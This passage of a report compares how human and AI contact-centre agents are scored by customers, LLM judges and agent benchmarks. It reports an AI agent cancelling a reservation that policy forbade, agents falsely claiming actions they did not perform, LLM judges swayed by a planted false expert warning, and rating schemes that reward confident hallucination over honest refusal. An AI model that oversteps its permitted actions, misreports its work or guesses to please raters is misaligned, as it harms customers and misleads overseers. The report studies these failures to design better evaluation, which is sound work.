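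| Experiment | Participants | Measure | With small talk | Without | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.91 | 5.79 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 387 | Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.27 | 5.90 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 388 | Points given (0 to 10) | 5.40 | 6.03 | 0.21 |

Small talk lowered the result in every experiment. The effect was weakest in the third, where the difference was about 13 cents and its 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero.

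Dharmaputri and colleagues argue that satisfaction drops because customers expect a machine to stick to business, so small talk surprises them and makes the exchange feel awkward. In the second experiment, small talk from the AI agent raised ratings of unexpectedness from 2.57 to 4.04 and ratings of awkwardness from 2.05 to 3.35, both on a scale of 1 to 7. This fits the explanation, but the researchers measured awkwardness and did not vary it. Someone who disliked the chat because it wasted time may also have called it awkward.

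The fourth experiment, with 403 people, compared small talk related to the purchase with small talk about flu. Satisfaction was higher with the related small talk (4.92) than with the small talk about flu (3.69). The experiment had no group without small talk, so it doesn't show whether relevant small talk is better than none.

None of the four experiments included a human agent. A person who spent six exchanges on flu precautions might annoy a customer with a missing parcel as much as an AI agent did. The results are a good reason not to reward an AI agent for this kind of talk, but they don't show that a human agent would gain from it. The script is also an extreme case, since most human agents earn their rapport points with a sentence or two.

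An earlier study, Han, Yin and Zhang's *Bots with Feelings* (2022), did include human agents, though it tested cheerfulness, not small talk. According to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), the researchers randomly assigned 155 people seeking help with a missing item to a cheerful human agent, a neutral human agent, a cheerful bot or a neutral bot. The cheerful agents used words such as "delighted" and more exclamation marks. Cheerfulness improved service ratings for human agents but had no effect on ratings for bots.

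This study makes the comparison needed to judge whether one rubric line for rapport suits both humans and AI, and its result counts against using one, but the evidence is thin. With about 39 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.64 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a modest benefit from a cheerful bot. The study also predates most AI agents built on large language models.

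A second experiment, with 88 people returning a textbook, found that the benefit depended on the customer. People who wanted a friendly relationship with the agent liked the cheerful bot, while people who wanted only a transaction rated it worse than a neutral one. An average effect of zero can therefore hide opposite reactions among customers. These results make Calabrio's banking scorecards, which give only the human agent credit for expressing gratitude throughout the call, easier to defend than a card that scores human and AI agents on the same courtesy items.

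### Empathy: the words and the label

Human and AI agents could score differently on empathy because AI agents may write more sympathetic sentences, or because reviewers may read the same sentence differently once they know who wrote it. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, measured both effects. They took 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. They told some participants that people had written all the texts, told others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing about who wrote them. Each participant rated five texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for three kinds of empathy: recognising the friend's feelings, sharing them, and wanting to help.

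Ratings depended more on the text itself than on the label saying who wrote it. Among the 641 participants in the first experiment, the AI's texts averaged 4.02 for overall quality and the human texts 3.58, a gap of 0.41 standard deviations. The label's effect did not meet the strict threshold the researchers had set for statistical significance (p < 0.01). The researchers excluded nearly a third of the original participants because they could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author. For the second experiment, with 500 participants, the researchers dropped the unlabelled group and repeated the label on every page with an icon.

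| Rating in the second experiment | Effect of AI authorship | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.59 | −0.31 |
| Recognising feelings | +0.67 | Not significant (p = 0.04) |
| Sharing feelings | Not significant | −0.33 |
| Wanting to help | +0.35 | Not significant (p = 0.012) |

The two non-significant label effects would have been significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. In the first experiment, texts labelled as AI-written also had the lowest average on all four measures, whether a human or an AI wrote them. A small penalty for the AI label is therefore more likely than no penalty.

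In practice, a reviewer would see AI texts labelled as AI and human texts labelled as human. With those labels, the AI texts in the first experiment scored 3.91 for overall quality and the human texts scored 3.64, a lead of 0.27 for the AI. When both were labelled as human, the AI's lead was 0.49, so labelling the texts accurately reduced it by almost half.

Participants in the study by Festor and colleagues read advice written to somebody else, much as a quality reviewer reads a transcript. A centre can remove the label's effect on reviewers by hiding whether a person or an AI agent wrote the messages, although reviewers will sometimes guess. The writing advantage may not be the same size in customer service, for two reasons. Relationship advice is largely sympathy, whereas a refund query has a right answer, and the researchers had picked the texts that earlier readers found most human.

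Labels seem to matter more when the reply is about the reader's own troubles. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 people described an emotional situation and received an AI-written reply. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive than those who knew an AI had. The difference came mostly from replies that stressed shared feeling and care, which fits the label's effect on shared feelings in Festor and colleagues' second experiment.

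Rubin and colleagues also found that people who suspected AI had helped write a supposedly human reply rated it lower. Human agents who send replies drafted by software could therefore get less credit for a sincere apology if customers notice.

Whether the customer wanted a human or an AI beforehand also changes the rating. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then assigned each person a partner at random, told them which kind they had, and let them chat for five minutes. The analysis covered 944 people. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the human partners were other participants given the same instructions to be supportive.

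Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it gave ratings 0.72 points higher for empathy and 1.22 points higher for satisfaction than those who got a person. Among people who had chosen a human, those who got the AI did not rate empathy significantly higher, but their satisfaction was still about half a point higher. An LLM judge found the same level of empathy in the AI's replies to both groups.

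Many centres let customers choose between a chat window and a telephone queue. Customers who dislike machines will then mostly avoid the AI agent, so its ratings will come mainly from those who like it. Sorting contacts by topic doesn't remove this form of case mix. A centre can deal with it by asking customers which kind of agent they prefer and comparing ratings only among people who gave the same answer.

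### Whether empathy goes with good service among people

A rubric line that distorts the comparison with AI agents might still be worth keeping if it identified good human agents. The best-known evidence that it doesn't is *Kick-Ass Customer Service* (Dixon, Ponomareff and colleagues, 2017), a magazine article by staff of the advisory firm CEB. They studied 1,440 customer-service workers in many industries and countries and sorted them into seven types. "Empathizers" listen sympathetically and enjoy solving other people's problems. "Controllers" are outspoken, like to show their expertise and tell customers what to do.

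| | Empathizers | Controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 32% | 15% |
| Share of managers who preferred the type | 42% | 2% |
| Rank for performance among the seven types | 4th | 1st |

The performance ranking combined customer effort, customer satisfaction, and productivity measures such as handle time. Controllers did best, especially at reducing customer effort. Gartner's *7 Customer Service Personality Types*, a later account of the research, says Controllers perform 10% better.

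The finding is weaker evidence against empathy lines than it appears. It compares types of worker, and a controller can make an empathy statement as easily as anyone else. From their interviews, Dixon and colleagues described controllers as quite empathetic, though more inclined to offer a solution than an apology. The measures also favoured brisk, directive workers, because handle time and customer effort both improve when a worker reaches the answer quickly. Companies had not assigned calls at random, so some of the difference could come from the calls each type received.

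The article gives a good reason to doubt scripted empathy. It criticises checklists that require staff to use the customer's name three times or apologise for any difficulty, because controllers do well partly by departing from such scripts. One large bank replaced its checklist with descriptions of behaviour, from novice to expert, in skills such as negotiation and building rapport. The number of customers who paid their balance during the call rose by 5%, and staff appeals against their quality scores fell from between 20 and 30 a month to fewer than five. The bank had no comparison group, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. It also continued to score rapport, but as a skill rather than by checking for set phrases.

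Smart Customer Service's *Customers Don't Want Apologies, They Want Solutions* describes a study in which a researcher named Singh and his team analysed 111 encounters between airport staff and customers, filmed by a reality television programme in the US and UK. They separated "relational work", such as apologising and showing sympathy, from problem-solving, and found that problem-solving mattered most to satisfaction when customers were short of time. Travellers about to miss a flight are an unusual group, though, and staff may apologise most when they have no solution to offer, which would make apologies look less useful than they are.

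Neither study tested an empathy line on a scorecard, but together they give a centre little reason to assume that awarding 15 points for an empathy statement will identify its best staff. A centre can check whether human agents who pass its empathy line also resolve more problems on comparable calls. If they don't, the case for keeping the line on either scorecard is weak.

### Admitting ignorance

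Calabrio rewards AI agents for communicating uncertainty and human agents for "can do" language. Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested how people rate an AI that admits it cannot answer, compared with one that gives a wrong answer, in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026). They showed 599 people in the United States 18 general questions each, on subjects such as health, law and finance. For each question they prepared a correct answer, a hallucination (a plausible but false answer) and a refusal. Each participant saw only one of the three.

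One group saw no refusals, and the other groups saw two or four among the 18 replies. Some refusals were a single sentence, and others added that there was too little information or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and rated the accuracy of every reply except the refusals.

| Reply | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | About 3.8 |
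| Hallucination | About 3.0 |
| Refusal with a reason, two in 18 | 1.91 |
| Refusal with a reason, four in 18 | 1.41 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.23 to 1.24 |

The first two figures are estimates from the overall averages and gaps that Nahar and colleagues report. A hallucination was about 0.75 points less satisfying than a correct answer but far more satisfying than any refusal.

Participants could partly detect the errors. Without being told which answers were false, they rated hallucinations 0.82 points less accurate than correct answers on a five-point scale. The averages imply ratings of about 3.9 for correct answers and 3.1 for hallucinations, so people doubted the false answers but did not reject them. Participants with a strong need for definite answers were worse at telling the two apart, with a gap of 0.72 points between their ratings, compared with 0.93 among those with a weak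 need.

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with rare refusals by 0.68 points, but made no statistically significant difference when refusals were frequent. Participants rated the answers the AI did give as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused.

If customers react in the same way, they will rate an AI agent higher for guessing than for declining to answer. An agent that replaced its hallucinations with rare, explained refusals would be more truthful but would lose about 1.1 points of satisfaction on each of those replies. The illustrative scorecard had the same fault, since an invented refund rule scored higher on it than an honest promise to check. Adding customer ratings to that scorecard would make the problem worse, and developers who tuned an AI agent on those ratings would train it to guess.

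The experiment probably makes refusals look worse than they would in a contact centre. When the AI refused, it didn't offer to find the answer or pass the question to someone who knew, as a good agent would. Participants also had nothing at stake, so false answers never harmed them. Their overall opinion of the AI, given after all 18 replies, was about the same whether or not it had refused, although those with a strong need for definite answers preferred an AI that never refused.

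The experiment had no human agents, so it doesn't show whether customers forgive a person more readily than an AI for not knowing an answer. Calabrio's different treatment of human and AI agents may reflect what customers want, or only what managers are used to asking of staff. Testing this would require the four groups described at the start of this section, with "I don't know, but I will find out" as the behaviour.

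### What a customer rating can compare

Customer ratings work best for comparing agents of the same kind. If a centre randomly assigns customers to one of two versions of its AI agent, both versions carry the same label and face the same mix of customer preferences, so neither the label nor the preferences can explain a difference in ratings. The same is true of two human agents who receive calls at random.

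A comparison between human and AI agents mixes how well each one behaved with how customers feel about machines. Random assignment doesn't separate the two, because the label comes with the agent. A centre can't add a fixed correction for the label either, because the label's effect varied so much across the experiments on sales calls, truck drivers and emotional support.

Customers' preferences are arguably part of quality. Someone who finds small talk with a machine awkward has had a worse experience, whatever the reason, and a company that adjusted its ratings to remove that effect would misjudge which customers were likely to leave. Unadjusted ratings from randomly assigned customers are therefore the right ones for deciding whether people or software should handle a certain kind of contact.

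The reply is less convincing when the rating is supposed to measure an agent's work. Temple University's *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms* summarises two field experiments on platforms that handle complaints. Customers were more satisfied when they could see who was serving them, and the staff worked faster and more effectively. But when the platform revealed ethnic backgrounds, customers favoured staff from the majority group. No fair employer would call those staff better at their jobs or pay them more for it. The example shows that a real preference can be unrelated to how well someone did the work, although disliking a machine wrongs nobody in the same way. A human agent's pay should not depend on whether customers like the AI agent used as the benchmark.

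Preferences can also change quickly. After the five-minute chats in Shi and colleagues' experiments, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose one for a future emotional conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, daily conversations also moved people's preferences towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. If contact-centre customers' preferences shift in the same way, an AI agent's ratings could rise from year to year without any improvement in its work.

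Preferences also can't justify a rating based on a false belief, such as one from a customer who expects a refund under a rule that doesn't exist. A centre could ask a sample of customers to rate the agent again once the refund is due, and compare how far scores fall for human and AI agents.

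## Automated scoring: what language-model judges reward, and what agent benchmarks check instead

Customers can rate a false answer highly and mark an agent down for being a machine. An LLM judge grades against the scorecard instead, and it can do so without a label showing whether a person or an AI agent handled the conversation. This doesn't make it neutral, because its scores also depend on its prompt and on features of the text that may have nothing to do with good service.

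### How a judge turns a transcript into a score

Automated scoring of a telephone call usually takes four steps:

1. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text and marks who is speaking. Chats skip this step.
2. The scoring system assembles a prompt from the transcript, the scorecard questions and instructions for answering them. Some systems add the company's policies or background about the agent.
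3. The language model writes an answer to each question, such as "yes" or "no", often with a reason.
4. Ordinary software converts the answers into points, leaves out lines that don't apply, adds up the rest and applies any automatic fail.

A language-model judge writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, so even irrelevant details in the prompt can affect that answer. If the prompt leaves out the refund policy, the judge is no more able to spot an invented rule than a human reviewer who has only the transcript.

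The last step, turning grades into a result, also involves choices. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, describe a system at the communications company Dialpad in which the judge grades six aspects of a conversation and flags any action that the AI agent claimed but did not perform. Software then passes the conversation only if the customer's request reached a proper end, the agent scored at least 4 out of 5 both for following the workflow and for staying within its rules, and neither the judge nor a separate rule-based check found a serious failure. The system doesn't add up points, so a good grade for communication can't make up for a falsely claimed action, as it could on a weighted scorecard.

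Before relying on a judge, a centre can calibrate it against human graders and rewrite its instructions, as Nubank did. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough evidence. A judge limited to yes or no has to guess whether an unfamiliar refund rule is real.

### Details that should not change a score

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, at Observe.AI, tested how easily irrelevant details change a judge's answers. They took 3,000 real contact-centre transcripts and 30 yes-or-no scorecard questions. They then made versions of each transcript that differed in one detail, such as the agent's name, and gave them to 18 language models. Claude 4 Sonnet, which was also one of the 18 models, and human checkers confirmed that the edits kept the meaning. The main measure was the flip rate:

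flip rate = pairs of versions that received different answers ÷ all pairs compared

A flip rate of 10% means that changing a detail reversed one answer in ten. Averaged over all the details, the rate ranged from 5.4% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 13.0% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B.

| Detail that changed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Agent's name, suggesting a different ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name plus phrases suggesting that ethnicity | 9.7% |
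| Politeness | 6.9% |
| Strength of emotional wording | 7.9% |
| Customer's profile, such as VIP status | 9.6% |
| Agent's past scores | 9.0% |
| Notes from the agent's past coaching | 16.4% |

On a ten-line scorecard, a flip rate of 16.4% would change an average of 1.6 answers per call. A flip on the greeting line lowers the score by 5 points, but a flip on the identity check can take a perfect conversation from 100 to zero.

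A judge that can examine the evidence may still defer to others' conclusions. In one example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a job had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database. It still marked the job as failed because its prompt included a false warning from a supposed expert.

This problem would mainly affect human agents. An AI agent normally has no coaching notes or years of service, and it won't slip into a second language out of habit. If a centre includes staff records in the judge's prompt, they can introduce errors into its human agents' scores but not its AI agents'. Leaving the records out loses no relevant information, since a past score is not evidence about today's call.

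The results for politeness and emotional wording are more reassuring, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues call the models unexpectedly robust to style. Part of each flip rate is noise, because the models gave inconsistent answers in about 3.8% of cases even when nothing had changed. But the flip rate counts changes in both directions. If warmer wording turned 5% of answers from no to yes and 3% from yes to no, the flip rate would be 8% but the net gain only 2 percentage points. A centre comparing human and AI agents needs the net figure, because an AI agent can use the warmer wording on every call.

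Choosing a more accurate model doesn't reliably lower the flip rate. The models matched the human answers on 66% to 94% of the original questions. GPT-4o was 83% accurate and had a flip rate of 8.5%, while a version of GPT-5-mini was 81% accurate and had a flip rate of 6.3%. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 79% accurate and had a flip rate of 10.6%. Instructions to be fair lowered the flip rate by at most 4.2 percentage points in the eight models tested and raised it slightly in one. Observe.AI sells automated scoring, so it had little reason to exaggerate these faults. But the test set had equal numbers of yes and no answers, and agents pass most lines on a typical scorecard, so rates in everyday use may differ.

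### Whether judges favour machine-written text

A transcript keeps its style even after the label identifying the agent as human or AI is removed. If judges prefer the way language models write, an AI agent will score higher than a person who gave the same help.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared how human readers and an LLM judge rated 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models. Both scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written them. The readers' ratings of the two sets differed by a statistically significant amount on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and both favoured the AI stories. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities, and gave every AI story a 5 on six of them, including fluency, originality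 and creativity.

Averaged over the 11 qualities, human readers rated the AI stories 0.14 points higher than the human stories, and the judge rated them 0.40 points higher. On creativity, though, the judge favored the AI stories by only 0.10 points, about the same as the readers' 0.11, partly because it had given the human stories an average of 4.90, which left little room for higher scores. The perfect scores are uninformative, like those on a rubric's courtesy line that an AI agent always passes. Even among the human stories, the judge's ratings were only weakly related to the readers'.

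Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) reported a harsher result from a Polish legal exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. They had three language models write a judgment for the exam, which qualifies members of the body that hears public procurement appeals. The official examiners graded the work, and so did GPT-4o, whose prompt included the grading criteria and a correct legal analysis.

| Model that wrote the judgment | Substance, examiners (of 90) | Substance, LLM judge (of 90) | Style, examiners (of 10) | Style, LLM judge (of 10) |
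|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

For the two stronger models, the language-model judge's style scores were within a point of the examiners', but its substance scores were at least 50 points too high. For the use of legal provisions, the examiners gave all three models zero and the judge gave each 28 points. The judge's totals ranged from 85 to 90 out of 100, while the examiners' ranged from 8 to 37, so the judge barely separated the best model from the worst. The pass mark was 50, so it would also have passed all three models, which the examiners failed.

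The exam suggests that fluent prose can hide bad reasoning from a judge even when the right answer is in the prompt. It doesn't show that judges prefer machine writing to human writing, because GPT-4o graded no human candidates. The examiners also knew the work was by AI, which may have made them stricter, though they thought the errors were too serious for that to matter.

Neither study concerns customer service, where texts are shorter and a refund figure is easier to check than a legal argument. A direct test would have one judge score human and AI service conversations that experts had found equally good, but no published study seems to have done this. The closest evidence compares AI agents with each other. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 graded how AI agents handled simulated complaints and rated DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly above GPT-5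 overall. If GPT-5 favours its own writing, the effect was too small to put it first.

The Dialpad results contain a hint of such favouritism. GPT-5 as judge passed 22.6% of the conversations that GPT-5 had handled and 20.0% of those handled by Qwen3.5-27B, whereas the four other judges all put Qwen3.5-27B ahead. The prompt did not name the model being graded, so any favouritism must have come from the text of the conversations. A gap of 2.6 points over 500 conversations could also be due to chance.

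Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some counter-evidence in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*. They tested six judges on 11 kinds of bias, with telecom support chatbots as the motivating example. The best judges generally scored the biased replies lower than the clean versions, so an obvious attempt to sway a judge may backfire. A preference for a model's ordinary style would be harder to detect, because the reply would not look like an attempt to sway the judge.

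A centre could test for that preference by adapting the Observe.AI method. It would take calls handled by people, have a language model reword the human agent's side without changing the facts or actions, and have the judge score both versions. Human readers would also need to grade both, because the rewording might make the answers clearer. If the judge's scores rose by more than the readers', the difference would estimate how much the judge favours machine style.

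### Agreement with people depends on the line

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at the bank NatWest that questions customers about fraud, scams and disputed payments and sends them to the right team. Experts and GPT-4.1 each rated its conversations yes or no on a list of qualities. They agreed 76% to 92% of the time on objective qualities such as compliance and factual accuracy, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and customer frustration. If each answered yes half the time, 60% agreement would give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.2.

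That result doesn't show whether the problem lies with the judge or the rubric line, because Atreya and colleagues don't report how often two experts agreed with each other about empathy. In the Taobao trial, a judge agreed closely with two research assistants on every item, including empathy, so a judge may be able to grade empathy when the instructions are narrow enough. But a centre that hasn't checked its own judge should not use the 20 points for empathy and rapport to compare human and AI agents.

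Raw agreement also overstates how reliable judges are. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that raw agreement exceeded chance-corrected agreement (kappa) by 33 to 41 points for every model. A judge advertised as having 85% agreement might therefore have a kappa of about 0.44 to 0.52. Models' rankings also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that did well on a public test may do badly on a centre's own calls.

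Surveys still list a preference for long answers among the main biases of language-model judges, but Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in any of the 21 models. Another common bias, favouring whichever answer comes first, arises when a judge compares two answers side by side, so it matters less for scorecards, which grade one conversation at a time.

A judge's verdicts can also match human grades even if they depend little on the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a simple classifier on the wording of rubric lines, without the graded answers, and it predicted a judge's verdicts better than chance. This could be harmless, since some lines are easier to pass than others. For example, most transcripts will pass a line that checks for a greeting.

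The researchers therefore ran a stricter test. They had a small language model write pairs of answers to health questions, one meant to satisfy a rubric line and the other to violate it. A good judge should pass the first and fail the second, but the verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers reversed the rubric line and kept the answer, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was also small and fairly old, so a current judge would probably do much better. A centre can easily run a similar test by replacing a correct refund rule in a transcript with a false one and checking whether the judge's verdict on correct information changes.

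### The case for calibrated judges

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so a language-model judge can improve on them without being perfect. COPC found good agreement among only about a quarter of the reviewers it assessed. *Testing the Testers* (2025) describes an early comparison in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (81%). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human grades are an unreliable standard because graders have biases and may struggle to assess long or complex answers.

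A language-model judge also applies the same instructions to every conversation, which helps when comparing two human agents or two versions of an AI agent. If a centre finds a fault in the instructions, it can correct them and rescore last month's calls, which is hard to do with human reviewers.

It helps less for comparing people with AI agents. Suppose a human reviewer's scores are off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Over 100 conversations, the error in the average shrinks to about 1 point. If a judge adds 5 points to machine-style text every time, the error is still 5 points after a million conversations. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues more generally that a judge's reliability puts no limit on its validity, in either direction.

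For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations in which an AI agent could change customer records. When an LLM judge graded the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final records with the correct ones, only 56.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from choosing between the two possible verdicts at random.

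In one conversation, a customer asked an airline's AI agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the chat ended politely, and the language-model judge passed the conversation. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes like this one, and the judge passed at least 10 of them, with or without the policy in its prompt. A stronger model passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

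### What benchmarks check in the records

A simple record check caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a language model. It compared whether the task called for a change to the records with whether one had occurred. This is a modest result, because the check tests for exactly that error and requires advance information about whether a change is allowed. A live centre doesn't have that information for most calls. The check would also pass an agent that issued a permitted refund for the wrong amount.

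Comparing the final records with the correct ones catches a wrong amount but can miss a broken rule. For example, an agent might refund the right person without checking their identity. Im cites earlier work on the same airline tasks in which 8% to 17% of the changes violated policy even though the final records were correct.

In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built JourneyBench, a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent follows each step of a procedure. They drew the procedures as charts of tasks and decisions, and all five contact-centre workers who reviewed the charts had to approve each one. Four of the ten charts passed, and they used three of those in the benchmark, covering online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications. A language model played the customer in 703 test conversations. In some of these the customer withheld information, and in others a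 software tool failed.

The score for a conversation is zero if the AI agent skips a required tool call, adds one or makes them in the wrong order. Otherwise, it is

score = details entered correctly ÷ details required

An agent that makes the right tool calls in the right order but gets one of five details wrong scores 0.8. The researchers describe one error in which a customer had a credit score of 720 but the AI agent entered 700, an example value from the tool's description. A reviewer with only the transcript could not see the error.

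GPT-4o averaged 0.564 when one long prompt contained the whole procedure and 0.717 when software gave it one step at a time. Both designs scored 0.87 when nothing went wrong. When a tool failed, the single prompt scored 0.51 and the step-by-step design scored 0.86. When a customer withheld information, the scores were 0.31 and 0.53. GPT-4o is now old, so these scores don't describe current AI agents, but the pattern suggests that a test of easy calls will miss most of the difference between the two designs.

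Balaji and colleagues also had an LLM judge score the benchmark conversations, using the scorecard that Observe.AI's clients use for quality checks. The conversations scored 84% overall and 88% for goal attainment, which the researchers call comparable to live calls. Those scores alone would not show a centre how often the AI agents had departed from the procedure. The two scales differ, since a single misplaced step sets the procedure score to zero, and a harmless extra step counts as much as a skipped risk assessment.

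### Recent scores, and how much they depend on the judge

For Dialpad's more recent benchmark (October 2026), Laskar and colleagues derived procedures from about 350,000 real support transcripts and tested 17 models on 500 simulated conversations. A rule-based program checked that the AI agent used every required tool, recovered if it tried to use an unavailable one, and ended the conversation. Five LLM judges then applied the stricter pass rule described earlier.

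| Model | Passed the rule-based check | Passed by the judges, on average | Lowest and highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% | 33.8% to 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 35.9% | 25.0% to 50.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 14.6% to 31.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 6.6% to 17.0% |

Here the judges were far stricter than the record check, whereas in Im's cases of forbidden changes they were more lenient. Part of the gap was unavoidable, because a conversation that failed the rule-based check could not pass with the judges. The rest arose because the check covered so little. An AI agent that used every required tool could still pass it after ignoring the policy or telling the customer something false.

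The judges agreed that GPT-5.4 was the best model but gave it different pass rates. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict 84.2% of the time on average, a kappa of 0.52. Switching from the strictest judge to the most lenient would raise GPT-5.4's pass rate from 34% to 59% with no change in service. Scores are therefore comparable, whether between human and AI agents or between years, only if the same judge gave them. The study had no human grades, so it can't show which judge was right.

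The pass rates probably understate what AI agents can do now, because Laskar and colleagues limited the models' reasoning where possible and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers kept only scenarios that GPT-5.5 had completed, so every scenario was achievable.

### Succeeding every time

Average pass rates also hide how dependable an AI agent is. Tau-bench, the 2024 forerunner of the benchmark that Im used, has a stricter measure called pass^k, the chance that an AI agent succeeds at the same task k times out of k. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

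pass^k = p^k

An AI agent that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row. Those eight attempts might be eight customers with the same problem.

The formula gives a different answer when tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose an AI agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth. Its average is still 90%, and so is its pass^8, because repeating a task never changes the result. Both agents would average 90 on a scorecard, even though the first is unpredictable and the second has a single fault that the centre can find and fix, or avoid by sending those customers to a person.

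### Which checks could apply to people

Human agents use software that records what they do, so a centre can check them in many of the same ways as AI agents. For both, it can check whether a promised refund exists, whether the amount is right, and whether anyone changed an account against the rules. These checks don't depend on writing style, so they avoid the possible bonus for machine-written text. They would also catch a human agent who closes a case without fixing the problem.

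For a fair comparison, an expert should decide the correct outcome for a sample of cases without knowing who handled them. The expert should also consider what each agent was allowed to do. If only human agents may waive a fee, the AI agent is right to hand the case over, and the centre should count a prompt handover as a success. The same applies to a human agent who passes a legal question to a specialist.

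JourneyBench's rule about exact steps would be unfair to human agents if applied in full. A person may sensibly reopen a record to double-check a figure, but the extra step would reduce the score to zero. The order of steps should count only where it protects someone, such as checking identity before revealing account details, and in those cases it should count equally for human and AI agents.

A centre could apply pass^k to its staff by having test callers put the same problem to eight human agents. If each has a 90% chance of handling it correctly, all eight will do so about 43% of the time, the same as eight attempts by an equally reliable AI agent. This measures the reliability of the service as a whole, but not of any one person, because each agent takes only one call. Giving one person the same problem eight times would not solve this, since they would probably recognise the test by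 the second or third call and remember the answer.

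## What happens to human agents under measures built for machines

Checking records works for people almost as well as for AI agents. Other measures built for software fit people badly because they count any variation as a fault. If an AI agent pauses for a minute or explains the same rule in five different ways, something probably needs fixing, but a human agent may have a good reason for doing either.

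| Measure | What it assumes about a human agent | What it would reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every conversation | Can keep to one standard through a whole shift | Caution, and habits the scorer can recognise |
| Sentiment score, an estimate of how positive or negative someone sounds | Shows feelings as everyone else does, and controls the mood of the call | Constant cheerfulness, and avoiding unwelcome news |
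| Response delay | Is idle during a pause | Filler messages, and answers sent before checking |
| Uniform wording | Makes a mistake by departing from the script | Reciting the script to a customer who needs something else |
| Comparison with an AI agent's speed | Does the same work on the same cases | Rushing hard cases or passing them on |

The last column is inferred from how each measure works, not from records of what staff did.

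Like chat duration, response delay is a poor measure of effort when agents serve several customers at once, as they do at Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an average chat there, the customer waited 171 seconds in total for replies, while the human agent spent 181 seconds in other customers' chats.

Fast replies can also put customers off. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 human agents and more than 250,000 conversations. When a chatbot had failed and handed the customer to a person, very quick replies made customers suspect they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies helped rebuild their trust, but a response-time target copied from an AI agent would penalise human agents for replying more slowly.

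Comparing human agents' handle times with an AI agent's has the case-mix problem described earlier, since people usually handle the harder contacts. It also sets a target that human agents can't reach even with coaching, because software can write a paragraph in seconds while serving other customers.

Scores also serve different purposes for people and software. In destinationCRM's *Should Machines Be Quality-Scoring Machines?*, Forrester analyst Christina McAllister argues that centres score people to coach them, but should score AI agents to find faults in a system that the centres can adjust almost at once. Constant scoring is useful for AI agents because of that speed. People can't change that quickly, and may learn more from one conversation with a good coach than from a score after every call.

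### What workers in UK call centres report

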